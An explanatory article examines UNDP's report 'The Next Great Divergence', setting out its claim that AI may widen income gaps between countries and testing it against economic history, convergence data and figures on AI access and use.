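# UNDP's "The Next Great Divergence" and its warning that AI may widen gaps between countries

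## What does the report claim, and how did Kanni Wignaraja present it?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published the report *The Next Great Divergence: Why AI May Widen Inequality Between Countries* on 2 December 2025. The title refers to the Great Divergence, when income gaps widened between industrialising countries and the rest of the world, mainly in the nineteenth century. Over much of the past fifty years, many poorer countries have grown faster than richer ones, so the ratio between their incomes has fallen, which economists call convergence. UNDP warns that artificial intelligence (AI) could reverse it.

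UNDP is the UN organisation that works on poverty, inequality and climate change, and it has partners in 170 countries, according to its *Development at Risk* (2025). The report comes from its Regional Bureau for Asia and the Pacific, which covers 36 countries through 24 country offices (UNDP, 2026). Most of the cases and many of the figures therefore come from that region, although the bureau presents its message as global. UNDP's 2019 Human Development Report had already warned that climate change and technology could set off a "new great divergence" in society, according to Daily Sabah's *UN report climate technology could produce severe inequalities* (2019).

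### Who made the report

The principal author is Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics (LSE), according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). He is a professor of economic psychology and also holds a post at New York University. Philip Schellekens, the bureau's chief economist, presented the findings at the launch and to the press.

Nine background papers support the main text, and the bureau collected them in UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence Background Papers* (2025). Four are on people (data gaps, human security, climate and biodiversity), three on the economy and two on governance. The contributors work at institutions including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Tsinghua University, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Aapti Institute in India. Muthukrishna co-wrote the paper on farming, health, education and transport.

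Both volumes carry a disclaimer that the findings do not represent the official position of UNDP or its member states. The foreword, which a Chinese site reproduced under the title UNDP's *新一轮大分化* (2025), says the region is so diverse that sweeping conclusions about the whole of it are hard to reach. That caution is relevant when UNDP officials extend the conclusions to the whole world.

### The argument, step by step

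UNDP's argument starts from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like steam power or electricity, spreads across most of the economy and changes how it works. In the first background paper, Catherine Tucker and Nan Clement of MIT infer from this that AI's effects are likely to be profound. They also infer that the effects will take a long time, because the economy has to change before anyone can use the technology well. They give the example of electricity, which people at first used mainly for lighting and which factories built for steam adopted piecemeal.

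The report accepts that countries need not drift apart, because AI can also "help latecomers catch up". Kurtenbach (2025) quoted this passage in the Associated Press article *UN warns about AI becoming another 'Great Divergence'*. The report warns of divergence because AI is arriving in an already unequal world. In Asia and the Pacific, average income in Singapore, at the top, is about 200 times that in Afghanistan, near the bottom. Schellekens (2025), in the launch slides, *The Next Great Divergence*, calls this the widest range of any world region.

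UNDP describes three channels through which AI affects a country: people, economy and governance. In the slides, Schellekens contrasts "dividends" with "disruptions" for each channel.

The people channel covers health, schooling, food and safety. In north-east India, flood-forecasting systems have doubled the accuracy of predictions and lengthened the warning time, according to UNDP's summary page for *The Next Great Divergence*. But Ramla Khalidi, who heads UNDP's office in Viet Nam, warned when presenting the report there that where registries are weak, algorithms for disaster response may overlook the people most at risk (Khalidi, 2025, *Viet Nam launch of the Regional Human Development Report*).

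Online gig work is a good example from the economy because AI can both help and harm the same worker. The Aapti Institute studied these workers in India and Indonesia for one of the background papers, and Schellekens's slides describe AI as both "partner and rival" to them.

UNDP's favourite positive example in governance is Traffy Fondue, a platform that people in Bangkok use to report everyday problems to city agencies. It has handled nearly 600,000 reports. The corresponding example of harm is an automated welfare system that denies someone a benefit without giving a reason or a way to appeal.

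So far the argument describes what AI can do in any country. Two further concepts explain why the results should differ between countries. The *capability gap* is countries' unequal ability to gain from AI, and the *vulnerability gap* their unequal ability to withstand the harm it may do. Schellekens's slides trace both through the three channels:

| Channel | Capability gap | Vulnerability gap |
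|---|---|---|
| People | Wealthier countries improve health and skills quickly with AI; elsewhere adoption is too fragmented to bring the same gains | Poorer countries lack data registries, so social protection may miss the people who most need it |
| Economy | Leading economies capture the rise in productivity; latecomers lack the digital systems to take part | Rich countries can pay for retraining; lower-income ones, with Viet Nam and the Philippines as the examples, face job losses without the budget to cushion them |
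| Governance | Advanced governments detect and answer needs in real time; poorer administrations cannot modernise and lose legitimacy | Weak regulators come to rely on opaque foreign systems that they cannot audit |

The second gap, in vulnerability, makes the warning severe because poorer countries could become worse off even if they use little AI themselves. If they merely adopted AI late, they would stay where they were while others pulled ahead. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article that UNDP lists under Muthukrishna's name, gives electricity as an example. A country with a fragile power system that runs on fossil fuels may host data centres for the global AI industry, suffer the environmental damage and keep little of the economic value.

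Katie Silver, a technology reporter on the panel at the Bangkok launch, described another way AI could widen gaps between countries. She said companies export models they trained on Western material, and once a government has built one into national systems, it is very hard to remove, even if it doesn't suit the country's culture.

UNDP concludes from all this that inequality between countries may rise unless governments act. This is the least supported step in the argument. The slides list forces that pull countries together and forces that push them apart, and UNDP judges that the second group, the "centrifugal forces", is likely to dominate. The slides show no calculation comparing the two, so a reader can accept every row of the table and still doubt the conclusion.

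### Wignaraja's framing

Kanni Wignaraja, a Sri Lankan economist with more than thirty years in the UN, was the bureau's regional director and a UN Assistant Secretary-General when the report came out. She had begun presenting its case ten days earlier in *Racing Ahead or Left Behind*, a UNDP article dated 22 November 2025 and listed as hers on her UNDP author page, *Kanni Wignaraja*.

The article defines the Next Great Divergence as a period of rising inequality between countries due to AI. It then describes the divergence in terms of power, as a widening gap between "those who shape AI and those who are shaped by it", meaning the countries that build the tools and systems and those that absorb the impact. Wignaraja used nearly the same words in UNDP's press release of 2 December, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), where she also said that many countries "are still at the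 starting line".

This is a different test from the income ratio. A country that used imported AI well could grow faster than the United States and so converge on income. It would still be on the wrong side of Wignaraja's gap if it had no say in how the systems it depends on are designed.

At the Bangkok launch, Wignaraja said that with AI, governments cannot rely on "the same triggers or the same pace of catch-up" as in the past half-century of convergence. A country's starting position "matters more than ever", she said, and without action "we will see inequalities widen fast". *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* (2025), UNDP's account of the launch, reports these remarks without supporting evidence. Her claim about starting positions is empirical, and the case for treating AI differently from earlier technologies depends heavily on it.

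Wignaraja also said that UNDP's first concern is what AI does to whoever is most at risk, which across most of the region means a young woman. If you protect her, Wignaraja argued, "you protect the entire population". This focus fits UNDP's findings that women's jobs are more exposed to automation than men's and that young people are already losing entry-level work. It fits less well with the report's title, which refers to divergence between countries. A policy that keeps a young woman in Dhaka from falling behind men there won't necessarily keep Bangladesh from falling behind Singapore. In the slides, Schellekens calls for the debate to move from inequality within countries to inequality between them, whereas Wignaraja's example partly returns it to inequality within countries.

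Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Digital Futures Lab in India, came closer to joining the two concerns. On the launch panel, she distinguished inequality in access to AI from inequality in resilience, in protection and in when countries become able to use it. She also warned that the entry-level jobs where people learn a profession are disappearing, and said governments should rethink training and apprenticeships. Aneja praised the report for cutting through the hype, but she had co-written one of its background papers. UNDP's account of the panel quotes nobody who disputed the main claim.

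Seven months earlier, Wignaraja had written more hopefully about AI. Her article for UNDP, *Generative Human Development* (May 2025), is subtitled "AI as a supercharger of progress in the Asia Pacific". It describes projects such as a chatbot that explains public services in Nepal and AI for better-targeted social protection in Malaysia. It mentions fears of job losses and wider income gaps as one side of a polarised debate, but does not mention gaps widening between countries. The two positions are compatible, since the later report also predicts large gains for countries that prepare, but the emphasis had moved from what AI can do for a country to which countries will be able to use it.

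### How certain is the warning?

UNDP's officials stated the claim with varying confidence. The title uses "may", and the summary page refers to a "potential period of rising inequality between countries". The slides use the stronger "likely to dominate", while Muthukrishna's article of January 2026 returns to "may dominate" in an otherwise very similar sentence. Wignaraja's November article makes the strongest claim, that the divergence is "already upon us" unless countries take corrective action now. She presumably meant that it has begun but that governments can still stop it, since the wording makes little sense if read literally.

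On 2 December Schellekens told reporters in Geneva, by video from Bangkok, "We think that AI is heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" (Reuters, carried by ThePrint as *AI could increase divide between rich and poor states, UN report warns*). But at the launch the same day he asked for humility, saying that "none of us really has a crystal ball" and that people had been "getting tech wrong" for 2,500 years. His slides cite Socrates, who feared that writing would ruin memory, and Thomas Edison, who expected film to replace textbooks. The aim, he said, was to map "plausible pathways" between hysteria and hype.

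Calling divergence a plausible pathway is a much weaker claim than forecasting a new era. The official summary, UN Information Service Geneva's *UN Geneva Press Briefing* (2025), narrows the difference by also reporting Schellekens as saying that the right steps now could prevent divergence. His forecast, then, was for a world in which governments fail to act. Even so, "heralding" expresses an expectation rather than the possibility in the title, and news agencies quoted the expectation. The report can fairly be held to the conditional claim that, on present policies, AI is more likely to widen the gaps between countries than to narrow them.

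In Geneva, Schellekens also gave richer countries a reason to care. He said that if inequality keeps rising, the effects on security and undocumented migration will become "more daunting", according to the fuller version of the Reuters story, Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025).

### What UNDP recommends

Muthukrishna's January article reduces the advice to three choices. The first is to prioritize human capital by teaching data and computer science, training civil servants to govern data, and spreading AI literacy through society. The article draws this lesson from One Laptop per Child, a scheme that supplied laptops to schoolchildren in poorer countries. Many of the laptops went unused or were misused because the schools lacked trained teachers, good local content and reliable connections.

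At the launch, Muthukrishna advised governments to build the basic infrastructure and then attend to the "soft elements". According to the article, training should come alongside the technology. "Skills before devices" would slightly overstate the argument, which is that equipment achieves little by itself.

UNDP also proposes that neighbouring states treat compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI models), data and the models themselves as regional public goods, since no small country can afford them alone. It suggests a shared cloud for AI research in South-East Asia and a joint South Asian effort to build language models for local languages. Pooling would also give these countries more bargaining power with the few large technology companies that now supply them. The article does not say who would pay, or how governments that compete for data centres would agree on where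 to put a shared one.

Finally, UNDP rejects a single template. What works in Singapore, Schellekens told the Geneva reporters, may not work in Papua New Guinea. The roadmaps differ by capacity:

- Lower-capacity countries should concentrate on connectivity, power and affordable devices. They can meanwhile use AI that runs offline, for instance to sort patients by urgency or to advise farmers over basic phones.
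- Transitional-capacity countries should turn pilots that have worked into national systems, set rules for privacy and data, and avoid dependence on one supplier.
- Higher-capacity countries should lead on standards, safety and competition, and share models and expertise with their neighbours.

At the launch, Thailand served as an example of how institutions can govern AI. Saksil Segkhonthod, a senior expert at the country's agency for electronic transactions, said a little-noticed AI governance "clinic" became a national centre almost overnight after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Thailand now works on AI governance at four levels: national bodies keep the rules coherent, regulators guide their own sectors, organisations govern their own use, and individuals learn the basics.

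The slides add a short timetable. Within twelve months, governments are to expand electricity, internet access and devices, start basic AI training and set up a task force on inclusion. They are to invest in compute and local data centres in the second year, and have mature regulation and stable finance within five years. The slides list the expansion of electricity, internet access and devices under "quick wins", though this is the hardest step for the countries at the bottom of the 200-fold range, which have been trying to extend their power grids for decades.

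## Does the comparison with the Industrial Revolution hold?

According to UNDP, most countries were poor in 1800, with life expectancy below 40 and literacy rarely above 12%. UNDP wrote in its January article that regions started with "almost no income gap" between them. Steam engines and mechanised production then made a few countries far richer by 1900. Catch-up came much later, and in UNDP's slides Schellekens calls it a "Great Convergence" that was "only great for some".

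His chart uses the Maddison Project, which estimates GDP per head (a country's output divided by its population) for about 169 countries. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), world growth took off only after 1820, and by 2020 average income was almost fourteen times its 1820 level.

Angus Maddison, the economist who gave the project its name, compared seventeen "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world. Average income in the Western group was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, according to Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017). Much of this widening came later than UNDP's dates suggest, with incomes moving apart faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. Up to 1913, median growth was 1.2% a year in the West and 0.6% elsewhere.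 Compounded, those rates raise the ratio to only a little over 3 by 1913. From then until 2000, median growth was almost 2% a year in the West and 1% elsewhere.

The words "divergence, big time" on the same slide are the title of a 1997 paper by the economist Lant Pritchett. He wanted to measure how far countries' incomes had moved apart since 1870, but hardly any poor country has income data that old. He reasoned instead that because people can't survive below a certain income, a country that is still very poor today can't have grown much since 1870. The growth of rich countries is well documented, so the gap must have widened, and Pritchett estimated that the gap between the richest and poorest countries had grown roughly fivefold by 1990. His paper establishes the size of the divergence but largely doesn't explain what caused it.

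Kenneth Pomeranz, whose book *The Great Divergence* (2000) made the term famous, asked why industrial growth began in Britain and not in China.

### Was there really no gap in 1800?

Pomeranz thought earlier historians should have compared Britain with China's richest region, the Yangzi Delta, instead of with the whole of China. On that basis he saw "a world of surprising resemblances" before 1800, as Frankema (2024) recounts in a review of the debate, *From the Great Divergence to South–South Divergence*.

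Economic historians have since reconstructed national accounts from tax returns, parish registers, farm accounts and similar records, and the results partly contradict Pomeranz. Broadberry and Zhai (2025) found in *Innovation and the Great Divergence* that the Yangzi Delta kept roughly level with Britain and the Netherlands until about 1700. After that, income per head fell in the Delta while it rose in Britain. Pomeranz has accepted an eighteenth-century date for the divergence. By the 1820s, income per head in the Delta was about half the Dutch level but some 75% higher than in China as a whole, so average income in the Netherlands was about three and a half times China's.

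That is hard to reconcile with "almost no income gap". The phrase is easier to defend as a contrast with the present, when average incomes in rich countries are more than 50 times those in the poorest, according to Our World in Data.

None of the early figures is firm. Our World in Data (2025) warns that official statistics do not fully cover GDP before 1900, or before 1950 in sub-Saharan Africa. For 1820 to 2000, Comin and Mestieri had to fill in a median starting income for 106 of the 145 non-Western countries. The date of China's divergence from Europe is also still disputed. Peter Solar criticised Broadberry, Guan and Li's treatment of government spending and proposed a different chronology. They corrected the error he had found and still dated the divergence to about 1700.

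Scholars disagree more about the causes than about the dates, and the causes matter more for the comparison with AI. UNDP wrote that "new general-purpose technologies" drove the Industrial Revolution. Pomeranz emphasised coal and colonies, which he regarded as Britain's good fortune. Robert Allen agrees that coal was indispensable but also credits unusually high wages. Other scholars in Frankema's review point to a culture of scientific enquiry, or to political and economic institutions. Jeffrey Williamson links nineteenth-century trade and European imperialism to the failure of much of the global South to diversify its production. Broadberry and Zhai favour "innovation", but they use the term to cover new trade routes, banking and the move from farming to industry as well as machinery.

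If foreign rule did much of the damage, a new technology won't necessarily repeat it now that most states govern themselves. At the height of imperialism, a handful of European governments controlled more than half of the world's population. But Frankema thinks that countries developing late still face limited state autonomy, global competition and very large technology gaps, so the difference from the imperial era is one of degree. Read cautiously, the history shows that a powerful technology can coincide with a huge divergence, but not that the technology is enough to cause one.

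### Divergence without anyone getting poorer

An invented example shows how much AI would have to change growth rates to produce another divergence. Country A has an income of $50,000 per person, growing at 2% a year. Country B has $5,000, growing at 4%. Their incomes are converging in relative terms, even though the gap in dollars grows from $45,000 to almost $69,000 over 25 years.

In a second case, AI adds two points to A's growth and nothing to B's. UNDP's slides give a gain of two points or more as a possibility. In a third case, A gains the same two points and B loses one, perhaps because AI takes over work that B used to export.

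| After 25 years | A's income | B's income | Ratio (10 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: A grows 2%, B 4% | $82,000 | $13,300 | 6.2 |
| AI adds two points to A only: both grow 4% | $133,300 | $13,300 | 10 |
| B also loses a point: A grows 4%, B 3% | $133,300 | $10,500 | 12.7 |

The last case is a divergence by any definition, but B's income has doubled. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Between 1820 and 2000, income per head rose more than eighteenfold in Maddison's Western countries and almost fivefold elsewhere, so the rest of the world became much richer while falling much further behind.

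In the middle case, a large boost that goes entirely to the rich country, A, only stops convergence. The ratio starts to rise when AI's boost to A's growth exceeds its boost to B's by more than B's existing lead in growth. UNDP's warning thus depends on how unequally AI raises growth and how fast poorer countries were catching up beforehand.

### Fast arrival, unequal use

AI has spread much faster than steam power did, but that may not protect poorer countries from falling behind again. The best historical evidence that it won't is a 2018 study by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri in the American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics. Schellekens cites it, but only in the spare slides at the end of his presentation.

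The study distinguishes the *adoption lag*, which is how long after its invention a technology reaches a country, from the *intensity of use*, which is how much the country uses it once it arrives. The phrase "access to technology" usually covers both. For example, if you plot telephone lines relative to the size of the economy, year by year, the curves have much the same shape in different countries. A curve further to the right means a longer adoption lag, and a lower curve means less intensive use. Comin and Mestieri estimated both measures for 25 technologies in 139 countries, after allowing for the fact that richer countries buy more of everything. They kept the roughly 65% of cases in which the data gave a plausible and precise estimate.

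The average lag was 42 years, but it had shrunk dramatically. It had also shrunk faster outside the West, so the difference in arrival times narrowed. Intensity went the other way: relative to the West, it was about 0.5% lower for each year later that a technology was invented. A selection of their estimates shows both movements:

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use (West = 100) |
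|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47 |

Comin and Mestieri used the two trends in a growth model to simulate incomes from the Industrial Revolution to 2000. The simulated income gap between the West and the rest widened by a factor of 2.95 after 1820, about 75% of the actual 3.9-fold increase. The late arrival of technologies explained half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, unequal use of technologies widened the gap while arrival times narrowed it. If the gap in intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

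AI's quick arrival removes the nineteenth-century problem of late adoption but leaves the twentieth-century problem of unequal intensity of use. Mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other, as Comin (2016) noted, but incomes did not level out as a result. UNDP stresses that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries, but this shows only how quickly AI arrived. Comin and Mestieri measured intensity by quantities such as tonnes of steel or numbers of computers, and a count of people who have tried a chatbot is not a comparable measure.

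However, the study supports UNDP less than it first appears to. The gap in use was larger for telephones and cars than for personal computers or the internet, so it did not widen steadily with each new invention. Invention date explains only about a tenth of the variation in intensity of use outside the West. Comin and Mestieri also considered a single break around 1860 instead of a continuous decline. The continuous version fitted better, but a break would give no particular reason to expect a wider gap for AI than for the internet. They also did not explain why intensity diverged. They checked whether newer technologies needed more capital or were more often general-purpose, and found little support for either idea.

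The simulation accounts well for the long divergence but misses the convergence that UNDP fears losing. It has the West still growing 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the rest in 2000, when the actual gap between the average northern and southern country had been shrinking for more than a decade.

Tucker and Clement expect AI's effects to be slow, and in the simulation, too, a new technology takes decades to become a large part of an economy. Tara Sinclair, an economist at George Washington University, expects AI to need 20 or 30 years to be really transformative, according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution*. AI could reach every country long before its effect on the ratio between their incomes is visible.

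### Was convergence still under way?

The long narrowing of income gaps between countries, which UNDP fears AI will reverse, did happen. Frankema divided average income in 40 northern economies by average income in 105 southern ones, counting every country equally so that China and India would not dominate. The ratio peaked in the late 1980s and then fell rapidly to its 1950s level. The gap between Britain and China began to narrow about ten years earlier. British incomes were 16 times Chinese incomes at the peak and less than 3 times by 2020.

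For the average developing country, then, catch-up lasted closer to thirty years than to fifty, and it reversed only the widening since the 1950s. "Only great for some" is also fair, because income gaps *within* the global South have widened since at least 1950. They widened faster in the 1980s, when an expanding group of Asian economies kept growing while large parts of Africa and Latin America had their "lost decades".

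Since 2019, developing economies other than China and India have largely stopped catching up with advanced ones. They are heading for "nearly a decade of lost convergence", according to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), published in June. On its blog, the Bank said it expects them as a group to have gained no ground on advanced economies between the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and 2028. Indermit Gill, a senior vice president at the Bank, wrote that nearly one in two developing economies had failed to narrow the gap since 2019. Fortune (2026) reported that a quarter of developing economies, and half of those that are fragile or affected by conflict, will be poorer at the end of 2026 than before the pandemic.

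Weighting countries by population shows much more convergence than counting each country once, because of China and India. The Bank forecasts growth of 4.2% in China and 6.6% in India in 2026, against 1.5% in advanced economies. These figures are for total output, some of which goes to a growing population, but both countries are clearly still catching up.

The Bank's figures do not continue Frankema's series, because the Bank pools the output of a whole group of countries at market exchange rates, which gives larger economies more weight, while Frankema weights countries equally and uses data adjusted for differences in living costs. Convergence has stalled in the aggregate, but Gill's count implies that slightly more than half of developing economies did narrow the gap.

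The Bank attributes the stall to repeated shocks since 2019, including the energy crisis that followed conflict in the Middle East, rather than to AI. It counts investment in AI among the few things still supporting world growth.

The stall weakens UNDP's story because AI cannot reverse a catch-up that had already ended in many countries. But it also makes the warning stronger. In the arithmetic above, Country B was growing two percentage points faster than A, so AI had to favour A by more than that before the ratio rose. A country without faster growth has no such margin, and even a small, lasting advantage for the rich would push it further behind. If the ratio does rise over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether AI is the cause, because expensive energy and debt may explain the rise equally well.

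### The same history, opposite policies

UNDP's 2019 warning of a "new great divergence" also rested on a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. The *Human Development Report 2019* described a new gap in higher education and broadband, which people increasingly need in order to compete. Fixed broadband subscriptions were growing 15 times faster in the most developed countries than in the least developed. When UNDP released the report, it said a divergence driven by AI and digital technologies was "not inevitable". It proposed fair pay for online piecework, lifelong learning and an international agreement on taxing digital business. This warning came three years before ChatGPT, and the 2025 report made it more specific by concentrating on gaps between countries.

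The White House drew a different lesson in January 2026. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, also opened its paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, with the Industrial Revolution and cited Pomeranz's book. If AI is as transformative, the council asked, "should we expect this to lead to a second Great Divergence?" It treats such a divergence mainly as a race to win, and credits the Trump administration with "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance" through deregulation, infrastructure and technology exports.

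Many of the Council's comparisons are between the United States and other large or rich economies. For example, private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 exceeded $470 billion in the United States but was roughly $50 billion in the European Union. A second Great Divergence in this sense could leave Germany behind as well as Bangladesh. The Council also acknowledged that AI's effect on GDP is uncertain, with estimates in the studies it collected ranging from 1% to more than 45%.

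UNDP and the Council agree on what happened in the nineteenth century and on the risk that leading countries will pull further ahead. They disagree about whether a government should try to prevent this or try to be the leader, and income data cannot settle that question. The two policies are partly compatible. A poorer country that imported American AI and used it intensively would avoid the pattern that Comin and Mestieri found, but it would still face the dependence that worried Wignaraja.

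## How unequally are countries placed to use AI?

To use imported AI intensively, a country needs people who are online, can work with the tools and speak a language the tools handle well. "The central fault line in the AI era is capability," Schellekens said in UNDP's press release. UNDP takes most of its supporting figures from other organisations, and some figures are much better evidence of a capability gap than others.

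### Electricity and the internet

Roughly a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, according to UNDP. The internet data in its slides come from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that counts people as online if they have used the internet in the past three months. This is a good measure of who has no access at all, but it groups someone who occasionally borrows a phone with an office worker who has fast broadband.

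Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the Global North with the Global South, roughly the rich and the developing countries. It covers each step between having electricity and using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code:

| Share of people who | Global North | Global South | South relative to North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 91% |
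| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 73% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 69% |
| Used generative AI in early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 56% |

About a third of people in the Global South are offline, a larger share than in Asia and the Pacific. Electricity explains little of the difference in AI use across the South as a whole but matters a great deal in the poorest places. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools had no regular electricity in 2024 and 68% had no consistent internet connection, according to the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

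Internet access explains more of the gap. By Microsoft's figures, about 31% of people online in the North use AI, against about 23% in the South. If the same share of people were online in the South as in the North, and the newcomers used AI at the same rate as those already online there, use in the South would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because Microsoft adjusts its figures on AI use for internet access, which builds in part of the relationship.

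### Skills, devices and language

The ITU also reports that only about one in four urban residents of Asia and the Pacific, and fewer than one in five rural residents, can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. These figures indicate reasonably well how many people could do office work with data, but not how many could use a chatbot, which answers questions in ordinary language. Later in the same article, UNDP applies the rural figure too broadly when it writes that fewer than 20% of rural residents are capable of "basic digital tasks", since plenty of people who have never opened a spreadsheet send messages and make payments by phone.

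Illiteracy is a more serious obstacle. The World Bank reports that 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text. Voice tools may help these children ask a question, but the children will struggle to check the answer against anything written.

Smartphone ownership in South Asia is up to 40% lower among women than among men, according to UNDP. UNDP's slides credit the phone data to GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, which surveyed consumers in five Asian countries in 2024, including Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The 40% figure is the widest gap found, and it is relative, so if half of men own a smartphone, 30% of women do. This inequality is within countries, and it affects the gap between countries only because a country where many women lack smartphones has fewer potential users of AI.

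UNDP said that rural and indigenous communities "often remain invisible" in training datasets, but it did not say how much is missing. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* offers firmer evidence about languages. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, most people speak a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text to train a model on. Fewer people use AI in these countries than would be expected from the countries' incomes and internet access.

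The problem is shrinking fast for larger languages. On a standard test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese in 2025. Microsoft credits better models for much of the recent rise in AI use in Japan and South Korea, although new government policies took effect in Japan at the same time. Even in Laos, the share of people using AI rose by 31% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026.

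Missing data can also make AI less accurate for people who do have access to it. The World Bank describes a British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 that performed much worse on data from Viet Nam because the patients were so different. Another tool, which screens for a diabetic eye disease, rejected more than 20% of nurses' images because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in the training images.

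### Compute and capital

UNDP reports that China accounts for nearly 70% of the world's AI patents and that six economies in the region together have more than 3,100 newly funded AI companies. By both measures, AI development in Asia is concentrated in a few places. But a patent count does not measure how valuable the inventions are, and a company count treats a small start-up the same as a large company.

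UNDP lists computing power among the factors that decide which countries will gain from AI, but its slides and summary page give no figures for compute by country. The slides do give estimates of how much electricity and water data centres worldwide are likely to use by 2030, based on projections by the International Energy Agency.

The United States had about 74% of the world's AI compute in May 2025, and China came second, according to a January 2026 paper from the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The council took the figure from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of large computing clusters. According to a note under the council's chart, the database covers only about 10 to 20% of global capacity. The 74% is therefore a share of the clusters Epoch AI knows about, and the true American share is lower if Chinese owners disclose less than American ones. The United States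 probably still has a large lead, since Chinese developers trained almost all of their own models on US hardware.

Investment is similarly unequal. Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China, which came second. The private figure understates China's total spending, because the Chinese state was expected to spend about $56 billion on AI in 2025. Gulf states are also investing in AI. Saudi Arabia's new AI company, Humain, has a $10 billion venture fund, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building data centres with OpenAI and Nvidia.

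The World Bank expects five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) to make $775 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. Almost no poorer country could match that spending. Thailand's entire economy produced $577 billion in 2025, and Bangladesh's produced $458 billion.

These figures are good evidence that few countries can build the most advanced AI, but much weaker evidence about who can use it. The United States leads by a wide margin on compute and investment but comes 21st in Microsoft's ranking of countries by the share of people who use AI, behind Spain and Hungary.

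### The AI Preparedness Index

UNDP's main chart of unequal readiness uses the AI Preparedness Index, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compiled for 2023. The index combines four scores for each country:

- digital infrastructure
- human capital and labour-market policies
- innovation and economic integration
- regulation and ethics

High-income countries score well on the index, and UNDP presents this as evidence that they are better placed to benefit from AI. But much of what the index measures is how developed a country is, so it would track income closely even if AI did not exist. Rich countries have better internet connections, more schooling, more research and stronger legal systems, partly because they can afford them and partly because these things helped make them rich.

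The scores also date from 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old for most of the year, so they cannot reflect later changes such as the rapid improvement of AI in Asian languages.

The IMF's readiness scores show that countries start from unequal positions, but not that the countries with high scores will grow faster. Testing that would mean scoring countries and then comparing their later growth, and not enough time has passed to do this for AI. History gives some reason for doubt, since an internet readiness index compiled in 1990 would have put China and Viet Nam far below the United States, and both went on to grow much faster. Schellekens's slides nevertheless state that unequal preparedness "will manifest itself" in unequal gains and losses.

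### Who actually uses AI?

Figures on use are better evidence than readiness scores because they measure what people do. UNDP reports that 1.2 billion people use AI, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. It also reports that two in three people use AI in some high-income economies, compared with only about 5% in many low-income countries.

UNDP's summary page doesn't include a source for these figures. The closest match is Microsoft's report of November 2025, published a month before UNDP's. In that report, 59.4% of working-age people in the UAE and 58.6% in Singapore used AI, both somewhat less than two in three. In some of the least developed countries, the share was below 10%.

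Microsoft's data for the first half of 2025 also imply that about 70% of AI users live in developing countries, even though few people there use AI. Use was 22.9% in the Global North, 13.1% in the Global South and 15.1% worldwide. These averages imply that about 80% of working-age people live in the South. Out of every 1,000 working-age people, then, 46 of the 200 in the North use AI, as do 105 of the 800 in the South. The South has nearly 70% of the users because it has four times as many people.

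The total of 1.2 billion is harder to reproduce. Microsoft's rate of 15.1% applies to people aged 15 to 64. There are about 5.3 billion of them, which gives a total of only 800 million. But 15.1% of the whole world population is about 1.2 billion, so someone may have applied the working-age rate to people of all ages.

One of UNDP's graphics wrongly gives "two in three" as the rate of AI use for high-income countries in general, when the text above it gives that rate only for some of them. In early 2026 the UAE was the only country above two-thirds, at 70.1%. Singapore was at 63.4%, France at 47.8% and the United States at 31.3%. South Africa was at 23.1% and ranked 46th of 147 economies, two places above Japan, according to IT-Online.

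### Is the gap in use growing?

Microsoft thinks so. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) has the subtitle "A Widening Digital Divide", and the company repeated the message when it updated the figures in May. Whether it is right depends on how you measure the gap:

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
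| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| Ratio of North to South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 |

The gap between North and South is clearly growing in percentage points, but the ratio between their adoption rates has hardly changed. Microsoft wrote that adoption in the North is growing "more than twice as fast", which is true in percentage points, but in relative terms use grew by about 11% in the North and 9% in the South in the latest period. If both groups are following a similar path and the North started earlier, the gap in percentage points will widen for a while and then narrow as the North runs out of new users. Three measurements over less than a year are too few to tell whether this is happening.

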